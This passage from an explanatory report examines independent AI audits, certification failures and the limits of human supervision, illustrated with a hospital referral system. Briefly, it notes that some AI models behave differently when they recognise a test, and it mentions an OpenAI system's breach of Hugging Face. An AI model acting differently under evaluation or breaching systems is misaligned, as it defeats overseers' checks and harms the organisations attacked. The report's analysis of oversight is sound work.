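Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of that figure comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's records suggest that the worst polluters cleaned up because an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where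 pollution was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and keep inventing readings, and if plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

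The rules of Gujarat's old audit system looked sound. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reporting. California's new rules for AI auditors rely on similar safeguards, and the audited company still pays the auditor. The Gujarat results are a reason to doubt that such safeguards are enough without independent rechecks, although AI auditors get more public attention than the auditors of textile plants did.

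### Why careless firms may want a certificate most

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites against the results of automated tests for spam, spyware and other nuisances. By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

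Edelman explains this by adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the worst applicants because they know their own quality better than the person making the offer does. Bad drivers, for example, have more reason than good drivers to buy generous car insurance. A seal likewise appeals to sites that would otherwise look suspicious, and if the certifier checks little, bad sites can get one as easily as good sites. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward led it to require a change from a member.

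For a certificate to be good news about its holder, trustworthy applicants must be more likely to hold one than untrustworthy firms are. Suppose that 100 companies make referral systems for hospitals, and 20 of them are careless. The careful companies mostly have good reputations already, so only 20 of the 80 apply for a certificate. Of the 20 careless ones, 15 apply. A lax certifier passes everyone:

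| | Certified companies | Careless among them | Uncertified companies | Careless among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax test: all 35 applicants pass | 35 | 15 (43%) | 65 | 5 (8%) |
| Strict test: 12 of the 15 careless applicants fail | 23 | 3 (13%) | 77 | 17 (22%) |

In a hypothetical example, a hospital that insists on a certificate does worse than one that picks at random if the test is lax, and better if the test is strict. A buyer therefore needs to know how many applicants fail. Making certification compulsory would remove the problem of who applies, since every company would have to take the test.

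TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's findings, saying that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every site it certified had to change something first. The automated tests also measured things that TRUSTe's privacy rules did not forbid, such as sending large amounts of email, and Edelman sat on the advisory board of the company that ran them. But the Federal Trade Commission (2015) later settled a complaint alleging that, between 2006 and 2013, TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised. None of this shows that the seal made any site worse, though it may have made visitors less careful. In the hospital, the equivalent would be nurses who stop checking because the system is certified.

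BBBOnLine, which ran a rival seal, examined applicants in more detail and did not have the same problem. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. Applications took a long time, few sites joined, and the programme eventually stopped accepting new ones. A voluntary certifier that depends on fees has a commercial reason to be lenient.

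### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Within two years of its entry into service, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced both crashes to the same software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the plane met the oncoming air. When that sensor failed on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way in March 2019.

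The FAA authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of its certification work. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing engineers were responsible for 87% of the 737 Max's certification by 2016, including the plans that covered MCAS. In its preliminary findings, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) pointed to inherent conflicts of interest among these employees, who were paid by the company whose work they were judging.

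FAA officials knew that MCAS existed. Boeing had mentioned the software at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but focused on the larger engines and other differences from earlier models, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. Boeing and the FAA could therefore follow the procedure even though the officials responsible for oversight did not understand the most dangerous part of the design.

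Boeing had also made faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond. In the model of expected harm, this amounts to assuming a high catch rate without good evidence. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut power to the control that MCAS was moving. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log, so the next crew had to work it out themselves and could not.

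No one can say whether FAA engineers would have caught the problem if they had done all the work themselves. The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, blames Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for weak oversight. A government examiner with poor information could have made the same mistake. Still, for most high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act leaves even more to the maker than the FAA did.

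### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices provide the largest body of evidence on externally reviewed AI products. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled devices through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker doesn't have to test the new device prospectively on patients. The older device may itself have had little testing, so gaps in the evidence can pass from one generation of devices to the next. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* shows the scale of these gaps.

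*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

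A later analysis makes the link look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. Before any adjustment, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Much of this gap disappears after adjusting for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, from 1.6% to 16.8% without a study and from 1.2% to 12.7% with one.

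Neither analysis can show that clinical testing prevents recalls. A careful company may run a clinical study and also write better software, in which case its devices would have had fewer recalls even without the study. Recalls are also a poor measure of accidents. A fault leads to a recall only if somebody notices and reports it, so a widely used device may have more recalls than an equally faulty one that hardly anyone uses. This may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest another possibility, that investors push such companies to launch too early.

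One proposed remedy is to require prospective testing, or to issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. With so many recalls in the first year, an expiring clearance seems sensible even if the causal question remains open. It would make the manufacturer look for faults when they tend to appear.

### What a clean test result can show

A system that passes every trial may still fail in use, and simple arithmetic shows how often. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

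p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

The rule explains why 3,000 letters without a mistake support a claim that the hospital's referral system errs less than 0.1% of the time. The same result is much weaker evidence about the mistakes that matter most. Suppose 2% of the letters, or 60, concern patients with cancer. The system handled all 60 correctly, so the upper bound on its error rate for cancer patients is 3/60, or 5%. In a region with a million referrals a year, 20,000 of them for cancer, the system could still misfile up to 1,000 of the cancer referrals.

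To bring the bound for cancer down to 0.1%, the laboratory would need 3,000 cancer letters. Finding that many by chance would mean collecting 150,000 ordinary letters, but the laboratory could instead search old records for patients who later turned out to have cancer. Concentrating the test on dangerous cases takes much less work than enlarging it, but some dangers are too rare even for this approach. At the old estimate of one fatal accident per 16 million miles of driving, a car would have to cover 48 million miles without a death before a tester could be 95% confident that it did better.

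The rule also applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If all the test letters come from three medical practices that use the same template, the laboratory learns little about how the program would handle letters from a practice that writes in free text. A review in the journal *Healthcare*, cited by Healthcare Brew, found that AI programs with strong results before sale "frequently" perform worse in varied real clinics. Published studies often lack the details that a hospital would need to predict this. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that, of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study, only one had results broken down by sex and two by age.

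People may also use a system in ways its maker didn't expect. Ren and colleagues found 31 devices with reports of such usage problems. Twelve of them (39%) had a recall, compared with under 4% of the other devices. A laboratory could test the referral system perfectly on letters from family doctors and still not learn what happens when a clinic starts feeding it discharge summaries.

Updates cause a related problem, because old test results apply to a new version only to the extent that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. Small changes can also add up over many versions. The 737 MAX, for example, was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and the agency approved it by amending the existing certificate. Makers update AI systems much more often, and some correct faults through ordinary software updates that never appear in the recall records.

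Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in the laboratory may not carry over to use.

### Who pays for an inquiry into an AI company

In 2026, METR investigated the OpenAI system's breach of Hugging Face. The investigation used about $400,000 of AI model credits, which OpenAI supplied for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). METR used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack.

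Unlike a fee, free credits pay for computing and don't add to anybody's salary, so METR had less to gain from pleasing OpenAI than a Gujarat auditor had from pleasing a textile plant. But OpenAI could supply fewer credits next time, or none, and few non-profit organisations could easily replace $400,000. Even if nobody mentions it, an investigator who expects to need the company's help again has a reason to be tactful.

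A model used to investigate another model from the same family may share its blind spots. An investigator could reduce this risk by repeating part of the analysis with another company's model, at extra cost.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't change the auditor's incentives. The Gujarat reforms went further by stopping plants from choosing or paying their auditors.

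A similar scheme for AI could charge every developer a levy, pay auditors from the common fund and have a second team repeat a random share of the tests. Repeating a test should be easier for software than for a factory, because the second team can examine an identical copy of the system, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week. Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Only a handful of organisations can currently examine the most capable models, and a developer may reasonably object to giving its secrets to an auditor it didn't choose. Hospital software has many more potential assessors, so the full scheme could start there.

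Public bodies can also provide experts whom the developers don't fund. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Governments would still need to give such experts enough computing power and access to investigate an incident as large as the Hugging Face breach.

### What an assessment has to examine

An honest and well-funded auditor can still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

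The article's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI-powered hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. At the hospital, a narrow audit might measure how often the referral system disagrees with a doctor but not how long patients wait after a mistake. The system could then pass its audit every year while the same kind of patient kept coming to harm.

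People who work in AI auditing share some of these worries. Brundage and colleagues had already warned in January that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. They propose that auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and change the scope of an audit when new problems emerge. The risks they list include ordinary errors, such as false medical information, as well as deliberate attacks and model theft.

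Broader audits cost more, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the cost rises with the level of assurance. They also describe auditing as a complement to regulation and to a company's own safety work. Auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, and companies need strong incentives to meet them. The hospital can provide some of that incentive by stating in its contract that it will stop paying for the referral system if the certificate lapses, and by keeping enough staff to sort the letters without the system.

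## What does a commitment to human supervision require?

An organisation that commits to having people supervise an AI system has to decide when they act, what they can change and how outsiders will know that the supervision is happening. EU law and US military policy settle some of these questions, but they leave the most expensive decision, how many people to employ, almost entirely to the organisation.

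### When the person acts

Supervision can take at least four forms, which the table applies to the hospital's referral system.

| Form | When the person acts | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Before it takes effect | A nurse confirms every classification before the booking office sees it |
| Watching with power to stop | While the system runs | A nurse follows the day's classifications on a dashboard and can halt the system |
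| Taking over on request | When the system hands over a case | The system sends the nurse any letter that it cannot classify confidently |
| Reviewing samples | Afterwards | A doctor rereads 2% of the letters each week |

Approving every letter takes about 16,700 hours a year, while rereading a random 2% takes about 330. But that 2% would contain only about 20 of the year's 1,000 errors, so sampling directly helps few patients and is more useful for finding out which kinds of letter the system misreads. Later review also works best where people can undo a mistake. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of banks, which sometimes discover fraud in time to reverse the transaction. A hospital that finds a misfiled cancer referral within a week can still move the patient up the queue, but after four months the harm may be permanent.

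A supervisor who can stop an AI system helps only if harm develops slowly enough for a person to understand it and react. Fuel injection in a car engine happens too fast for this, and a person watching an AI system edit complex software often cannot foresee what a change will do. At the hospital, a supervisor would have plenty of time but too much to watch, because about 4,000 letters arrive each working day. A nurse at a dashboard might notice that the share marked urgent had halved since the last update, but she would not notice one misfiled letter about a tumour.

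If the system hands over only the difficult letters, the nurses have far less to read, but the system has to recognise which letters are difficult. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. If the set for a letter contains only "non-urgent", the classification stands. If it contains both "urgent" and "non-urgent", the letter goes to a nurse. The probability is an average over all letters, so the set may be much less likely to contain the right answer for an unusual kind of letter. Nurses also don't see the letters that the system confidently misclassifies as non-urgent.

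### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, two terms that many writers use interchangeably. Control means acting on a system before or while it runs, through technical limits or operating decisions. Oversight means setting policy for the system or reviewing what it has done. For example, a nurse who changes a classification exercises control, while the hospital's board exercises oversight when it reads the quarterly error figures and decides whether to extend the system to another department.

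Oversight prevents harm only if someone with control acts on the findings. If the board learns that the system misreads letters about children, this doesn't help patients until somebody changes the settings or takes those letters out of the system. Control is also less effective without oversight, because nurses who correct letters one at a time may never find out that 200 of the errors have the same cause.

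The distinction between control and oversight depends partly on where the system ends. Manheim and Homewood imagine an automated factory line with a human inspector who rejects faulty products. The inspector helps to control the line's output if he counts as part of the line, but oversees the line if it ends at the last machine. They accept either description, provided that the organisation records which risks the supervision addresses, how it works and how it can fail. The EU's AI Act uses "human oversight" for both roles, and the term includes the power to override or stop a system.

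Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation to get a rough measure of supervision. This splits the catch rate, d, into three parts. If the nurses review 80% of the letters, notice 75% of the errors in them and rebook 90% of those patients in time, d is 54%. More nurses would raise coverage and a better screen would raise detection, but remediation depends on whether the clinic has urgent appointments to spare.

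### What a supervisor needs

According to Sterz and colleagues, a supervisor is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough to see when she should), self-control (she can control her own attention and actions) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk).

The override button on the nurse's screen gives her causal power only if using it can change what happens to the patient. If the urgent clinic is full and the booking office puts every patient she marks as urgent back in the ordinary queue, the button is a "pseudo-option", which appears to influence the outcome but does not. Time pressure can have the same effect if the booking office acts on a classification before she has finished the letter.

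To have epistemic access, she needs to see the letter as well as the classification, and to know which kinds of letter the system handles badly. If the family doctor has left out the decisive symptom, she also needs time to phone and ask. If she sees "non-urgent" before she reads the letter, she may pay more attention to the sentences that support it.

Her self-control is at risk because the work is monotonous. At an error rate of 0.1% and one letter a minute, she will see an error about once every 17 hours, or every two working days. Sterz and colleagues would not count a supervisor as effective if the job was so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, recommends stimulating tasks and some autonomy. The hospital could, for instance, let nurses alternate between checking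 letters and talking to patients.

Even a conscientious nurse's intention to supervise well can weaken if her manager also holds her responsible for keeping the urgent queue short, because each correction makes that harder. Paperwork may discourage her too. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may leave an output alone when they can't easily explain their doubts.

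On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a nurse who could not have changed the outcome isn't responsible for it, although people may still blame her. People in that position seem to feel their lack of control. In an experiment on supervising drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one. The finding is about what participants felt and doesn't show how many errors they would catch.

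Sterz and colleagues derived their conditions mainly from conceptual argument, and they do not say how much of each is enough. The conditions are most useful for finding what is missing. In the hospital's case, training the nurses better would achieve little until the clinic kept some urgent appointments free.

### What the AI Act requires of makers and users

Article 14 of the AI Act obliges the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the maker must enable supervisors to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

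- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The maker can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both.

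Most of the list corresponds to causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues find little in it about intentions, and they note that it omits understanding the system's input, which for the nurse is the letter. A screen that explained every classification but hid the letter might satisfy each item on the list, but it would hardly meet the article's general requirement of effective oversight.

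As the organisation that uses the system, the hospital is what the Act calls the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. For products such as the referral system, these duties apply from August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

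Neither article sets a general staffing level, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if the law considers it disproportionate. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) also criticises the Act for not covering oversight by the organisation as a whole or how long human oversight must last. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time for each letter, but until then the hospital could halve its nursing team without clearly breaking either article.

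### The duty to make supervisors aware of automation bias

The AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the duty to make supervisors aware of it will be easy to enforce. Suppose a regulator investigates after a nurse approves a wrong classification. The regulator can't directly observe the nurse's awareness, and a single mistake doesn't reveal bias, since the nurse may have read the letter carefully and misjudged it. Showing bias usually takes many decisions, and re-creating the hospital's working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine time stamps for signs that a supervisor wasn't paying attention.

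A court would also have to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose maker treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the maker's rule counts the result as unfair. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the supervisor to the maker's figure. The right decision is easier to establish for cancer referrals, because later tests usually show who was ill.

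The duty also fits poorly with the causes of automation bias. A maker controls the interface and the instructions, but the hospital controls workload, training and the working environment. The Act mentions automation bias only in the maker's duties, and a maker might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. Giving each nurse fewer letters could reduce the bias more, but the literal wording doesn't require this because it wouldn't necessarily make anyone more aware of the bias.

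Laux and Ruschemeier think the law can be read more broadly. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a maker's measures must work in practice, and that the hospital's duty to provide training and support should cover automation bias. They want technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change with the evidence. They also warn against overcorrection, since a nurse who distrusts every classification will raise many false alarms.

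### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has consented.

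An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off every output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court treated the calculation of a credit score as an automated decision where the lender relied on it decisively, even though a person at the lender could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22. They add that outsiders can almost never prove that a human really made a decision. At the hospital, for instance, a high rate of agreement with the system proves little because the system is right 99.9% of the time.

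The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, which the digital rights network EDRi (2026) describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states left the change out of a draft compromise.

### Human judgement over weapons

Accidents with autonomous weapons include attacks on the wrong target. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It combines this with the other two kinds of precaution, requiring that a weapon has performed reliably under realistic conditions and that trained operators can readily understand its interface. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

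The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. An article in War on the Rocks points out that it bans no type of autonomous weapon, and criticises talk of humans "in the loop" for implying continuous supervision. According to the article, people exercise judgement mainly when they decide to authorise force, before a weapon is deployed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has no formal definition. US diplomats defended this flexibility in 2016, saying that the right level depends on the circumstances.

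Just Security also describes a case where an early approval becomes outdated. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the original approval allows the drones to hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who gave it would be responsible if the drones attacked unlawfully.

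A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That month a Senate committee endorsed a draft law with the same standard of human judgement (the wording is in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft doesn't explain what the judgement would look like, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it would require the department to report incidents to Congress and share details of its safety testing. Congress could check those reports much more easily than it could decide whether a level of judgement was "appropriate".

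### Keeping the commitment when people are expensive

If ten nurses cost the hospital $1 million a year, dismissing five immediately starts saving $500,000 a year. The extra misfiled referrals come to light months later, if at all, and patients bear most of the harm. Managers who sincerely promised careful supervision will therefore come under pressure to reduce it.

A staffing ratio makes it harder for a hospital to quietly cut the time nurses have for each letter. If the hospital promises one nurse for every 100,000 letters a year, it must hire ten more nurses when the number of letters doubles from one million to two million. If it had promised only "ten nurses", it could keep that promise while the time per letter fell by half.

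The hospital can use logs to check whether the nurses are doing more than clicking "approve". A nurse who reads 10,000 letters should meet about ten errors and, at a catch rate of 60%, correct six. The chance that she would correct none is only about 1 in 400. But the hospital shouldn't set a quota for overrides, since nurses could meet it by changing classifications at random. It should also keep the logs for longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months, because a patient who waits four months for an appointment may not discover a mistake until after the record is deleted.

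The authority to stop the system is of little use without a plan for handling its work afterwards. If sorting a letter by hand takes three minutes, a day's 4,000 letters need 25 nurses working eight hours each. A nurse who knows that only ten are on duty will hesitate to stop the system. The hospital could arrange for reserve staff, or let her stop the system for one kind of letter while it continues to sort the rest.

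Manheim and Homewood argue that claims of supervision are indistinguishable from "safety-washing" unless the organisation publishes its documentation or has outsiders review it. The documentation also needs revising when the system's use changes. For example, a self-driving car may be safe on the assumption that a passenger can take over, but that assumption fails when its only passengers are children.

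Checking the supervision itself takes more resources. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and experiments, which are resource-intensive. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that the hospital employs ten trained nurses. The inspector could learn more by slipping misclassified letters with known answers into the queue, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.

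A commitment to human supervision is hardest to check when the supervised system is secret. Suppose two rival powers declared that humans would always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but published no agreed text. Outsiders could not tell whether "involved" meant approving each attack or only the launch of a weapon.

An agreed text would remove some of that ambiguity, but compliance would still be hard to verify. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, according to Just Security. In 2023, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. That restriction depends partly on operating procedure, so a foreign inspector could not confirm it by looking at the drone. The inspector would need the drone's software and mission records, which no military is likely to show to a rival.

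## How often do human supervisors catch an AI system's errors?

In experiments where clinicians saw an AI system's reading of a medical image, they caught between about a fifth and two thirds of its errors. These systems made errors much more often than a hospital would accept in daily use. A nurse who meets one misfiled letter in a thousand has a harder task, because people get worse at spotting something as it becomes rarer.

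### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the basic difficulty of supervising automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever they could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators then face the hardest moments of the job without the routine practice that used to prepare them. If the computer also weighs more factors than a person can, or decides faster, operators can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

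People also find it hard to keep watching. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The hospital's nurse encounters an error only about every 17 hours, so her attention has far longer to lapse. Some supervisors stop watching altogether, as the safety driver of an Uber test car did before it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

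*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause, a distinction it takes from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's wrong advice. Suppose a system highlights worrying sentences on a nurse's screen and wrongly rates a case "non-urgent". If she misses a line about weight loss because it isn't highlighted, she makes an omission error. If she reads the line but still accepts the rating because it came from the system, she makes a commission error.

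Bainbridge's worry about lost practice has some support from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it in the three months afterwards. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop, and three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

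### Rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

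People could miss rare targets because they are less able to tell them from everything else, which signal detection theory calls lower sensitivity, or because they need more evidence before saying "yes", which it calls a stricter criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people's criterion much stricter but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the pooled figure may be too high.

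The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every case whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms "nothing there" answers, which strengthens the habit of giving them. Telling nurses the outcome of every letter could therefore make them less likely to object.

Few of the pooled experiments used targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, but a game about airport security did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time and only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The referral system's error rate of 0.1% falls in the lower range. The comparison is loose because players search a picture for 78 kinds of object, while a nurse reads a letter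 to check that it makes sense.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people often pressed the wrong key in haste and corrected themselves when they could. That would help the hospital, where a nurse could reopen a letter to correct a mistake. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and reports that it also occurs among radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

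### Why a careful reviewer learns to flag less

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct decisions.

| | AI was wrong | AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags the case | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Reviewer lets it pass | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The reviewer flags 107 of the 1,000 cases and is right about 8 of them, so each flag has a more than 92% chance of being wrong. Each objection takes time to explain, and a colleague who has looked into twenty of her flags and found one or two real errors will start to skim the rest. She judges 899 cases correctly, but she would have been right about 990 if she had approved everything without reading it. A manager who ranks reviewers by accuracy would therefore rank her below someone who approves every case unread.

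A reviewer can make her flags more credible by requiring stronger evidence before she objects, but she then catches fewer errors. In the standard model of signal detection, if she cuts her false alarm rate from 10% to 1% while her sensitivity stays the same, her catch rate falls from 80% to about 42%. If she reviews 1,000 outputs containing 10 errors, she now raises about 14 flags, of which 4 are right. Her colleagues will find her much more reliable, although she misses 6 errors instead of 2.

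Whether the stricter standard is a mistake depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. The first reviewer raises 99 false alarms to catch 8 errors, or about 12 for each catch, so her flags do more good than harm if a missed error is more than about 12 times as harmful. A delayed cancer diagnosis surely does more harm than 12 unnecessary urgent appointments. But the nurse hears about the unnecessary appointments from an annoyed clinic the same week, while the delayed diagnosis comes to light months later in another department.

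With the same catch rate and false alarm rate, the problem is ten times worse at the referral system's error rate, where only one flag in 126 would be right.

### Clinicians who see wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, but the radiologists thought they came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

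Sánchez also describes a study of omission errors in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases, with and without AI prompts, while a device tracked their eyes. The figures below are for cancers that the AI failed to mark.

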